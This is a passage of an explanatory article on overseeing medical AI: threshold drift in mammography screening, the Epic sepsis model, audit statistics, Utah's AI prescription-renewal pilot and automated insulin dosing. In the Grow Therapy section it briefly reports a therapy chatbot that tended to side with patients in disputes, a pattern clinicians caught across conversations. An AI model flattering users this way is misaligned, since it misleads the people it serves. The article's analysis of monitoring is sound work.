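MASAI used one AI product with one make of mammography machine. The two NHS studies in London and Aberdeen used other products, and the four European programmes used three between them. Each product has its own scores and thresholds, so a low score from one may not mean the same as a low score from another.

The radiologists in MASAI were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. NHS readers, who include radiographers as well as radiologists, may do just as well, but MASAI does not provide evidence of that. Some of the Swedish radiologists, however, read fewer mammograms a year than the NHS minimum of 5,000.

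Arbitration may matter more than any of this. In MASAI, second readers could see the first reader's opinion, as they can at only some NHS centres, and radiologists decided which cases to discuss. They recalled about 2% of women, roughly half the rate in the London study's AI arm. An NHS service could copy MASAI's rule for assigning second readers and still get different results if its arbitrators dismissed more of the correct flags. EDITH's triage group is the closest NHS test of MASAI's approach, but it sends every case with a very high score to arbitration, whereas MASAI left the decision to the two readers.

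## What happens when an AI system makes the same mistake on many patients?

A faulty AI system makes the same mistake on every patient whose images trigger the fault, at every site that uses the system, until someone finds the cause. By contrast, a radiologist who overlooks a faint cancer at the end of a long day may well notice a similar one the next morning, and her colleagues will overlook different ones.

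Suppose screening services use one program to read the mammograms of a million women, 8,000 of whom have cancer. The program finds 90% of the cancers overall. It finds 92% on most mammography machines but only 72% on one model, which takes a tenth of the images. Among the women imaged on that model, it misses 224 of 800 cancers, 160 more than it would miss at 92%. A large group of human readers might also find 90% overall, and a manager who looked only at that average could not tell their results from the program's, but their misses would probably be spread more evenly across the machines.

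A second human reader helps because the two readers make partly different mistakes. Running the same program twice adds nothing because it repeats the same mistakes. But a fault with a single cause leaves a pattern that people can search for, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with the lapses of several hundred human readers.

### When the scores move and the threshold doesn't

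Many repeated mistakes come from distribution shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes new data differ from the data used to build or tune a system. In a hypothetical example, a program scores 10,000 mammograms from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more.

| Score | Women without cancer | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 8,920 | 6 |
| 60–69 | 600 | 4 |
| 70–79 | 250 | 8 |
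| 80 or more | 150 | 62 |

The program flags 470 women (4.7%) and finds 70 of the 80 cancers. Then the manufacturer of the mammography machines changes how they process images, and every score rises by ten points. Everyone who would have scored 60 or more now passes the threshold, so the program flags 1,074 women (10.7%). It finds four more cancers and raises 600 more false alarms. If the scores fall by ten points instead, it flags only 212 women and misses eight more cancers than it did before the change.

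A fall in the number of cases sent to arbitration does more harm than a rise, because the eight women go home with a normal result. It is also harder to notice, because arbitrators will complain within days if their workload doubles but may be pleased if it halves.

Moving the threshold by ten points would completely undo either change, because the women are still ranked in the same order. If the new images caused the program to score some cancers below healthy tissue, moving the threshold would not help, and the developer would have to retrain the program.

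### Google's system at 12 London sites

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system in two stages. They first ran it on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, most of them from 2015 and 2016. Measured against all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

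Despite these good averages, the system recommended recall for 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. Only 4,692 of the mammograms came from the newer machine, so they hardly affected the overall result.

The researchers then connected the system to two London services with 12 screening sites, where it assessed 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024 without influencing their care. They planned to keep its recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, but after about two weeks the rate was at least seven points higher at both services, so they raised the threshold.

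| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the target at the first service but not at the second, where the AI still recommended recall for more than twice as many women as the first reader did.

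The system could still tell cancer from healthy tissue. Researchers often measure this ability by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, counting only cancers found at or soon after screening. As in the invented example, the system ranked cases as well as before, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

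Kelly and colleagues think several changes combined to cause this. They had set the threshold on images about eight years older than the new ones, and the services had since installed newer machines. Human readers had also got better at clearing healthy women, which widened the gap between them and the AI. The mix of patients varied too, and the weekly figures fluctuated so much that a gradual change would have been hard to see.

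The trial run found only 73 cancers and followed the women for three months, so it can't show whether the higher threshold would have led to more interval cancers. It was also too small to show whether the system worked equally well for different groups of women. The larger set of past mammograms gave no consistent sign of unfairness by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but it included only 21 women of mixed ethnicity with cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A fault that affected only a small minority could therefore persist for years before there was enough data to detect it.

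### A software update in Aberdeen

The Aberdeen researchers had seen a larger shift before they began GEMINI. In work published in 2023, they ran Mia on 55,916 past screening examinations. At the developer's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

The developer calculated a new threshold from local images, but partway through the data the AI's monthly recall rate jumped from 8.3–13.2% to 23.8–38.6%. Nobody had changed the AI. Information stored with the images showed that each jump followed a software update on the mammography machine. The first reader's recall rate hardly changed, so people seem to have had no difficulty with the new images.

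The researchers were lucky that the four machines received the update at different times. Each machine's rate jumped when it was updated, so the researchers could rule out a change in the patients. If a manufacturer updated every machine in the country on the same weekend, the cause would be harder to find and every service would have the problem at once.

Using separate thresholds for the two software versions lowered the AI's recall rate to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. The developer needed images of cancers taken after the update to set the second threshold, but there were so few that the researchers had to supply 35 more. A service that installs such an update won't have those images on the first day, so it may have to run the AI silently again, or go back to two human readers, while it collects them.

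### One sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Epic Sepsis Model raised many false alarms at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUC there was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The gap came largely from how Epic had defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them, and was least useful for patients whose sepsis doctors had missed. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan study, the model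 flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version did better than the first at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

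All four health systems had tuned the model locally, but the right threshold still depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model produces a new prediction every 15 minutes, and the burden of false alerts looks heavier when each prediction is counted separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports roughly 24 false alerts for every true one by that count.

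The second version is also unreliable for some patients. Its developer advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At one health system, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them before sepsis began. Hospitals know about this gap and can plan for it. However, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

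### The missing invitations of 2018

Ordinary computer systems and paperwork can also fail many patients without anyone noticing. In May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that around 450,000 women in England had missed their final breast screening since 2009. The missed screenings might have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them, according to Healthcare IT News' *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds*. Officials thought the cause was an algorithm that chose women at random for AgeX, a trial of screening over a wider age range.

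The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that about 5,000 women had not received an invitation they were due, roughly one in 90 of the number announced. The trial's algorithm worked as designed but did not fit well with how screening units invited women. Staff made mistakes entering information into two complicated computer systems. Some units also fell behind schedule, and delays of a few months at each round added up until some women passed the upper age limit before their last invitation.

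The much larger number came from a badly worded document. In November 2013 a new specification for the programme called for screening women every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". Screening units had never worked that way. Many women had their last routine screen at 68 or 69, and their letters told them not to expect another invitation after 70. The review found no sign that anyone had meant to change the policy. But in 2018 officials counted every woman who had not been screened as the document described, including those whose last screen was due before it existed.

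The 5,000 real failures were hard to see because a woman who never gets an invitation doesn't know to complain. The Independent Breast Screening Review also found that the computer systems belonged to different organisations and nobody oversaw how they worked together. It recommended that quality checks cover whether units invite the right women at the right time.

The false alarm also did harm, because many women were anxious until they had the results of a catch-up screen. A service that uses AI could make the same mistake if it has no agreed statement of what the system is supposed to do. Its staff could then overlook a real fault for years or announce one that never existed.

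### Silent running and flag rates

Silent running revealed the London problem within two weeks, before it could affect any woman's care. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month silent run of Mia at South Birmingham's screening service. A silent run can also expose technical faults, such as the coding error that kept images from reaching the AI in GEMINI. It doesn't show how readers will respond to the AI's findings, and it can reveal few missed cancers unless researchers follow the women until their next screen.

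Once the system is in use, the flag rate is the quickest sign of trouble because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and its AI normally flags 6%, or 30 of them. Chance alone will often move the weekly count by five either way. A doubling to 60 would be obvious in the first week, but a rise to 7% would add only five flags a week. Over ten weeks, the smaller rise would add 50 flags to an expected 300, which is about three times the usual variation and worth investigating.

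Staff should track the percentage of women the program flags separately for each machine and software version, because a jump on one machine can disappear in the average for a whole service. They also need to investigate falls as well as rises. A steady rate is weak evidence that the program is working properly, because it can flag 6% of women every week and start flagging the wrong ones.

### Why random audits find few missed cancers

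A service can also ask experts to check a random sample of the AI's cases. If they find no errors in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The rule comes from the chance of finding no errors in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the error rate is p. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n.

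By the same calculation, if a fault affects 1% of patients, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A fairly small audit can therefore find a common fault, such as boxes drawn on the wrong breast, provided the experts recognise it.

Missed cancers are much rarer. In the London arbitration study, about three women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, and research cited by Lång and colleagues suggests that only 20–30% of such cancers look highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. At 25%, an audit could find about 0.75 missed cancers per 1,000 women. Experts who check 1,000 cleared mammograms and overlook nothing would still have a 47% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, finding none would rule out only rates above three per 1,000, four times the rate assumed here.

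If a fault doubled the number of visible missed cancers, 10,000 cleared mammograms would contain about 15 of them instead of the usual seven or eight. Experts auditing those mammograms at two minutes each would need more than 330 hours. They would also find fewer than 15, because people miss more cancers when they expect almost none.

Auditors can find more missed cancers by checking the mammograms where misses are most likely. In the invented table, one in 151 women who scored 60–69 had cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 of those who scored below 60, so checking the higher-scoring group would find about ten times as many cancers per mammogram. But six of the ten missed cancers were in women who scored below 60, whom the program had wrongly rated as very unlikely to have cancer, so a service also needs some random checks.

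### Planted cases and second systems

The service can get around the shortage of cancers by planting test cases whose answers it already knows. It could keep a set of old mammograms from women with confirmed cancer, run the AI on them every week and compare the scores with the previous week's. Any difference would mean that the AI had changed. Old images would not have exposed the problem in Aberdeen, though, because they were not taken on the updated mammography machine.

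Services can plant cases for human reviewers too, as Evans and colleagues did in their experiment on rare cancers. This would measure d in the formula for uncaught errors, which is how often reviewers catch the AI's errors under normal working conditions. Staff would have to remove the planted cases before anyone sent a result or booked an appointment.

A second automatic system can check every case, which people cannot. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in a chatbot that coaches patients between therapy sessions. Grow Therapy, which employs most of the researchers, makes the chatbot. While one language model writes each reply, another checks the patient's message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and alerts the patient's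 therapist.

Another model scores each of the 352,649 conversations held so far. Clinicians read only some of them, giving priority to those with safety alerts, low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of conversations that raised no concern.

The clinicians discovered that the safety model itself was repeatedly sending people who described panic-like symptoms to crisis services they didn't need, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. The reviewers also noticed that the chatbot tended to side with the patient in disputes with other people. Both patterns were easier to see across many conversations than in one.

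A second system adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose a program misses 5% of cancers and a checker misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of cancers get past both. If the checker's misses include all of the program's, 5% still get past both. Simpler checks are less likely to share the AI's faults. A daily count of images sent and results returned needs no AI, and it would reveal mammograms that never reached the program.

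### Authority to switch off

These checks protect patients only if someone can act on the results. Grow Therapy lets a therapist turn the chatbot off for one patient or for all of her patients. That helps when she sees a problem, but a fault across the whole network needs someone who can stop the system for everyone. A hospital should name that person in advance and agree on what would trigger a halt, such as a flag rate that exceeds the first reader's by more than a set amount.

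An AI system is harder to switch off once staff depend on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals were relying on them for patient care. A screening service that no longer has second readers would face a similar difficulty.

The service also has to find the patients the fault has already affected, which is much easier if it has stored the score, threshold and software version for each one. In the invented example where the scores fell by ten points, the program cleared 9,788 of the 10,000 women. Staff could use the stored records to find the 258 cleared women, including eight with cancer, whom the program would have flagged before the change, and check their mammograms first.

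## What changes when the system recommends or gives the treatment?

A clinician can't take back a wrong dose the way she can reread a wrongly cleared mammogram. Reviewing treatment afterwards can protect the patient only if someone can notice and undo an error before it does harm. Otherwise, somebody has to check the treatment beforehand, or the system has to work in steps so small that one wrong decision does little damage.

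### How long does an error take to do harm?

| | How soon a serious error can do harm | When someone is likely to notice | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescription | Hours to years, depending on the medicine | At the next blood test or appointment, or when the patient feels ill | Stop the medicine, though some damage may be permanent |
| Insulin dose | Within an hour or two | Within minutes if the patient wears a glucose sensor | Give sugar, or an emergency injection |
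| Radiation dose | During the session | Days or weeks later, unless the machine's own measurements reveal it | Treat the injury |

Suppose a system renews a woman's blood pressure tablets, but her kidneys have weakened since her doctor chose them. Another week on the tablets will probably do little harm, so a doctor who reviews the renewal on Friday can still phone her and stop them. But if nobody reviews the renewal or tests her blood, she may take the tablets for a year and discover the problem only when she feels ill. If the medicine were a blood thinner and she had started to bleed, a review on Friday could be too late.

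Rapid-acting insulin starts to lower blood glucose in about 15 minutes and is strongest after an hour or two. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or death. Without a glucose sensor to sound an alarm, a patient may sleep through an overdose instead of waking up and drinking some juice.

Doctors can't undo a dose of radiation, but they usually spread treatment over several sessions and can adjust the later ones to make up for a small error. If a physicist finds that the first of 20 sessions was 5% too strong, for example, the total is off by only 0.25%. Adjusting later sessions can't make up for a single enormous overdose.

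The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Earlier models had hardware that blocked an unsafe beam, but the Therac-25 left most of this protection to software. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator corrected a typing mistake so quickly that she triggered a bug. The machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received much less than his prescribed dose. He had actually received about a hundred times too much in under a second. Operators were used to these pauses, which had seemed harmless and happened about 40 times on some days at one clinic. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

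The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, so the hospital put the machine back into use, and it overdosed another patient three weeks after the first. The operator could have stopped the treatment, but she had seen hundreds of harmless warnings, which gave her reason to ignore new ones, and the machine's dose reading was too low.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot to renew their prescriptions. In October 2025, the company behind it, Doctronic, signed a contract with the state that lets the AI authorise renewals, which state law normally reserves for licensed professionals (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

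The patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It either proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. About 190 medicines are eligible, from antihistamines to blood thinners. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) lists the price as $4 per request.

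The contract removes the physician in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, sampled monthly |

In the contract, the 250 and the 1,000 are numbers of patients across the whole pilot, but Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines, followed by 1,000 more in each. The contract is the better authority, and the difference substantially affects what the first phase can prove.

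The evidence indicates that Doctronic's system had not got beyond Phase One, although some reports describe it as already renewing prescriptions autonomously. The state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed the pilot as being in Phase One after about three months. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill, though the company expected to automate fully soon. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each one. By the definitions used here, Doctronic's AI has therefore been an assistive system with permission to become autonomous.

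### What 250 patients can show

Suppose physicians review 250 patients' renewals and find no dangerous error. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If the AI then renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, up to 1,200 of those renewals could be dangerous. An error that endangers one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing among the 250. Adding the 1,000 patients of Phase Two would lower the upper limit to 0.24% if physicians still found no dangerous error.

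These limits describe the average over all medicines. The list has about 190, so a sample of 250 patients has little more than one per medicine, and common drugs such as statins would take up most of the places. Only a handful of the patients might be on blood thinners, where a mistake can do harm within hours. If physicians instead reviewed 250 requests in each group of medicines, they could establish the 1.2% limit for blood thinners separately. That test would be much better, but still weak for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

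Phase Three would add evidence slowly. If the AI renewed 500 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 10%, they would read 50 files a month. If none of those 50 contained a dangerous error, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 6%.

The state does not have to advance the pilot when the count reaches 250. Its officials have said that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. By September, the company had received over 2,000 requests, and doctors were apparently still approving every renewal.

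### What the physicians agreed with

In May the state released results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises as percentages. They work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a blood test | 6 |
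| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Thought the AI too cautious | 9 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals, which is encouraging, but they were judging from information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't ask, both the AI and the physician could approve the same unsafe renewal. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing a decision the AI had already made, which makes agreement easier. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the state had begun an independent review.

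The other 9% were not necessarily dangerous. According to the status page, Doctronic rated the disagreements reported by then as a minor-to-moderate risk at most, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. But a patient harmed by an outdated prescription might not connect the harm with the renewal, so the lack of reports doesn't establish that no one was harmed.

If the same percentages held in Phase Three, the AI would renew 7,200 out of 10,000 requests and pass 2,800 to physicians. If physicians disputed 9% of the renewals, or 648, a 5–10% sample would contain between 32 and 65 of them, and about 600 would go out without a physician seeing them. Physicians would review at most 720 sampled renewals on top of the 2,800 cases passed to them, so most of their remaining work would come from the AI's caution. A company could save more of their time by making the AI less cautious,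 but the state says it welcomes overcaution for now and isn't rushing to reduce it.

On 22 October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published later data that Doctronic had given the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% that the AI had proposed to renew in the May results. The two figures may count different things, since a request can end before the AI makes any proposal if the patient gives up or asks for a medicine that isn't on the list. If the pilot was still in Phase One, a doctor must also have been involved in the requests that the AI "completed".

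Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals, they would make up more than 2% of them. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

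Utah's medical licensing board learned about the state's AI prescription pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and other medicines, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he was afraid nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

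The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, that medical experts had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Physician approval addresses the board's fear about patients in April, but not its fear about Phases Two and Three, which are the reason for running the pilot. In those phases, the AI would issue renewals before a physician had seen them.

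Two weeks later, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed the harder question of what the AI can see. It explains that Surescripts records what a pharmacy dispensed, while a full health record also shows blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay. A doctor may have told a patient to stop a medicine that still looks active in the dispensing data. The memorandum acknowledges that these gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

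It nevertheless recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. Its main reason is that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same document asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. Nonalgorithmic says that two other listed drugs, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, also need blood tests. It also quotes a commentary by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which says that "[r]ules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

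For the riskiest medicines, the memorandum does match the checks to how quickly harm could occur. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the request to a physician. They would start with a 30-day supply and have to see a physician at about day 90. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

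The case for the pilot is that going without a renewal is also risky, for example when someone runs out of blood pressure tablets. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and in busy clinics a covering doctor often approves refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Having a chatbot ask every patient about side effects could well be a more careful check than that. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the doctors' opposition as resistance to affordable care.

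Two of the figures used to support the pilot are weak evidence for it. The memorandum cites 125,000 US deaths a year linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But many patients miss doses because they forget, can't afford the drug or dislike its side effects, so faster renewals would help only some of them. Supporters also cite a company study in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Those visits were mostly for new complaints, so the study offers little evidence that the AI can judge whether a long-standing prescription still suits a patient. According to the pilot's status page, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

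According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, finds the contract unclear about who is responsible for injuries. She also warns of "scope creep": once a system is in use, its vendor may change it substantially without the scrutiny that the first version received. For example, a licensing board might review a system for renewing statins, and the vendor might later extend it to heart failure without a similar review.

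Utah is trying AI in more kinds of treatment, though with other companies and new contracts. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the state announced three more pilots in October. One is a second refill service, August AI, which will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Another, Nolla Health, lets an AI write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then reviews at least 10% a month. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is easier to defend here than for blood thinners, because the most likely side effects are redness and peeling, which patients will see for themselves. Nolla also met the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

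### Insulin pumps that decide for themselves

People with type 1 diabetes already trust software to dose insulin, a much faster-acting drug. Automated insulin delivery is the strongest example of treatment without a clinician approving each dose, because it has good trial results and years of routine use.

A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a pump. An algorithm predicts future glucose and adjusts the insulin, and the next reading shows the result. One widely used version, Control-IQ, predicts 30 minutes ahead. It gives more background insulin if predicted glucose is above 160 mg/dL (8.9 mmol/L), less if it is below 112.5, and none if it is below 70. If predicted glucose is above 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount. The patient still has to enter meals into the pump.

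With a reading every five minutes, the system makes 288 decisions a day, or about 26,000 between clinic visits three months apart. No clinician could approve them all, so the clinician sets the patient's starting doses and reviews the results in bulk, while the patient responds to alarms. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump returns to a preset rate.

The small steps make this safe. Suppose a patient normally gets 1.2 units an hour, or 0.1 units every five minutes, and one unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. If one wrong reading makes the pump double its rate, she gets an extra 0.1 units, which lowers her glucose by 5 mg/dL. The pump returns to the right rate at the next correct reading. A person who gives five units too many can't correct the mistake this way, because the pump can withhold future insulin but can't remove what is already in the body.

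The protection fails if the readings stay wrong. Three hours of doubled insulin would add 3.6 units, enough to lower her glucose by 180 mg/dL and put her in serious danger. The algorithm would make 36 small decisions from one faulty sensor, each reasonable if the reading were correct. The systems therefore need caps on delivery, and patients are told to check their glucose with a finger prick when a reading doesn't match how they feel.

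Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They assigned 112 patients to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automation. The share of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed near 59% without it. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points equals about two hours and 40 minutes a day. Time below 70 also fell slightly with automation. No one in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One patient in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the equipment that carries insulin into the body failed.

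Recalls show similar weak points around the algorithm:

- In 2023, Insulet corrected an Android app for its Omnipod 5 pump that could drop a decimal point when the user typed it first. Someone who entered .5 units could get 5.
- In 2024, Tandem recalled an iPhone app used with its Control-IQ pumps. The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could stop the insulin. The FDA had received 224 reports of injuries by mid-April.
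- In 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings. It had reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected, including among people who dosed by hand. An automated pump that believed such a reading would withhold insulin the patient needed.

A clinician who approved each dose would probably have missed all three, because she would have seen the same false reading or the dose the patient seemed to have entered. The safeguards that help are an independent measurement, a limit on any single dose and an alarm that still works when the pump stops.

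### Instructions to the patient

UpDoc falls between Doctronic and the pump. US regulators have cleared it to tell patients how much insulin to take, within limits set by a clinician. The clinician approves the rules and the range once. UpDoc then works out each instruction autonomously within that range, and the patient injects the dose.

Two of its founders had tested the idea with a voice assistant on a smart speaker. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues followed 32 adults for eight weeks. Half reported their glucose to the assistant, which adjusted their long-acting insulin by a set protocol, and half had usual care. The median time to reach a suitable dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with usual care. Glucose came under control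 in 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant and four of the 16 without.

Doctors usually raise long-acting insulin in small steps over several weeks, and many patients wait for an appointment before each step. The assistant removed that wait. But sixteen patients are too few to reveal a rare dangerous instruction. Even if none of them received one, the true rate could still be nearly 20% by the rule of three. Patient safety therefore depends heavily on the maximum dose set by the clinician. That limit doesn't protect a patient who has stopped eating and whose usual dose, though well below the limit, is now too high.

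### Better advice in Kenya, but not clearly better health

Most treatment software still only advises a clinician, who then decides. Even good advice may not improve patients' outcomes much. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, reported in 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

An earlier study in Nairobi shows how clinicians respond to such advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. A language model read the notes as the clinician typed them and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at a red alert before going on, but they could reject it. For a comparison group of clinicians, the software generated alerts without showing them.

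At first, about 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinicians could see the alerts. After Penda had colleagues coach the clinicians and tracked how they used the system, the rate fell to about 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% among the rest. Physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. In that group, 3.8% of patients later reported that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but chance could explain the difference.

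A better diagnosis may make no difference to the patient. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up on their own. Two possible diagnoses may call for the same drug, or the patient may not be able to afford the right drug. The clinician may also correct the diagnosis in the notes but leave the prescription unchanged.

A real benefit could also be too small for a trial to detect. If treatment fails in 4% of patients and AI advice prevents one failure in ten, the rate falls to 3.6%. A trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In a clinic network with a million visits a year, the same difference would mean 4,000 fewer failed treatments.

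## When should AI assist a clinician, and when may it replace one?

Penda's clinicians could reject any of the AI's alerts, while an insulin pump doses its user without a doctor reviewing each dose. People now disagree about how much of medicine should work like the pump. In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that keeps physicians at the centre of care. The same week, an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* predicted that AI alone would soon give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, who doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

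### The case for a clinician on every decision

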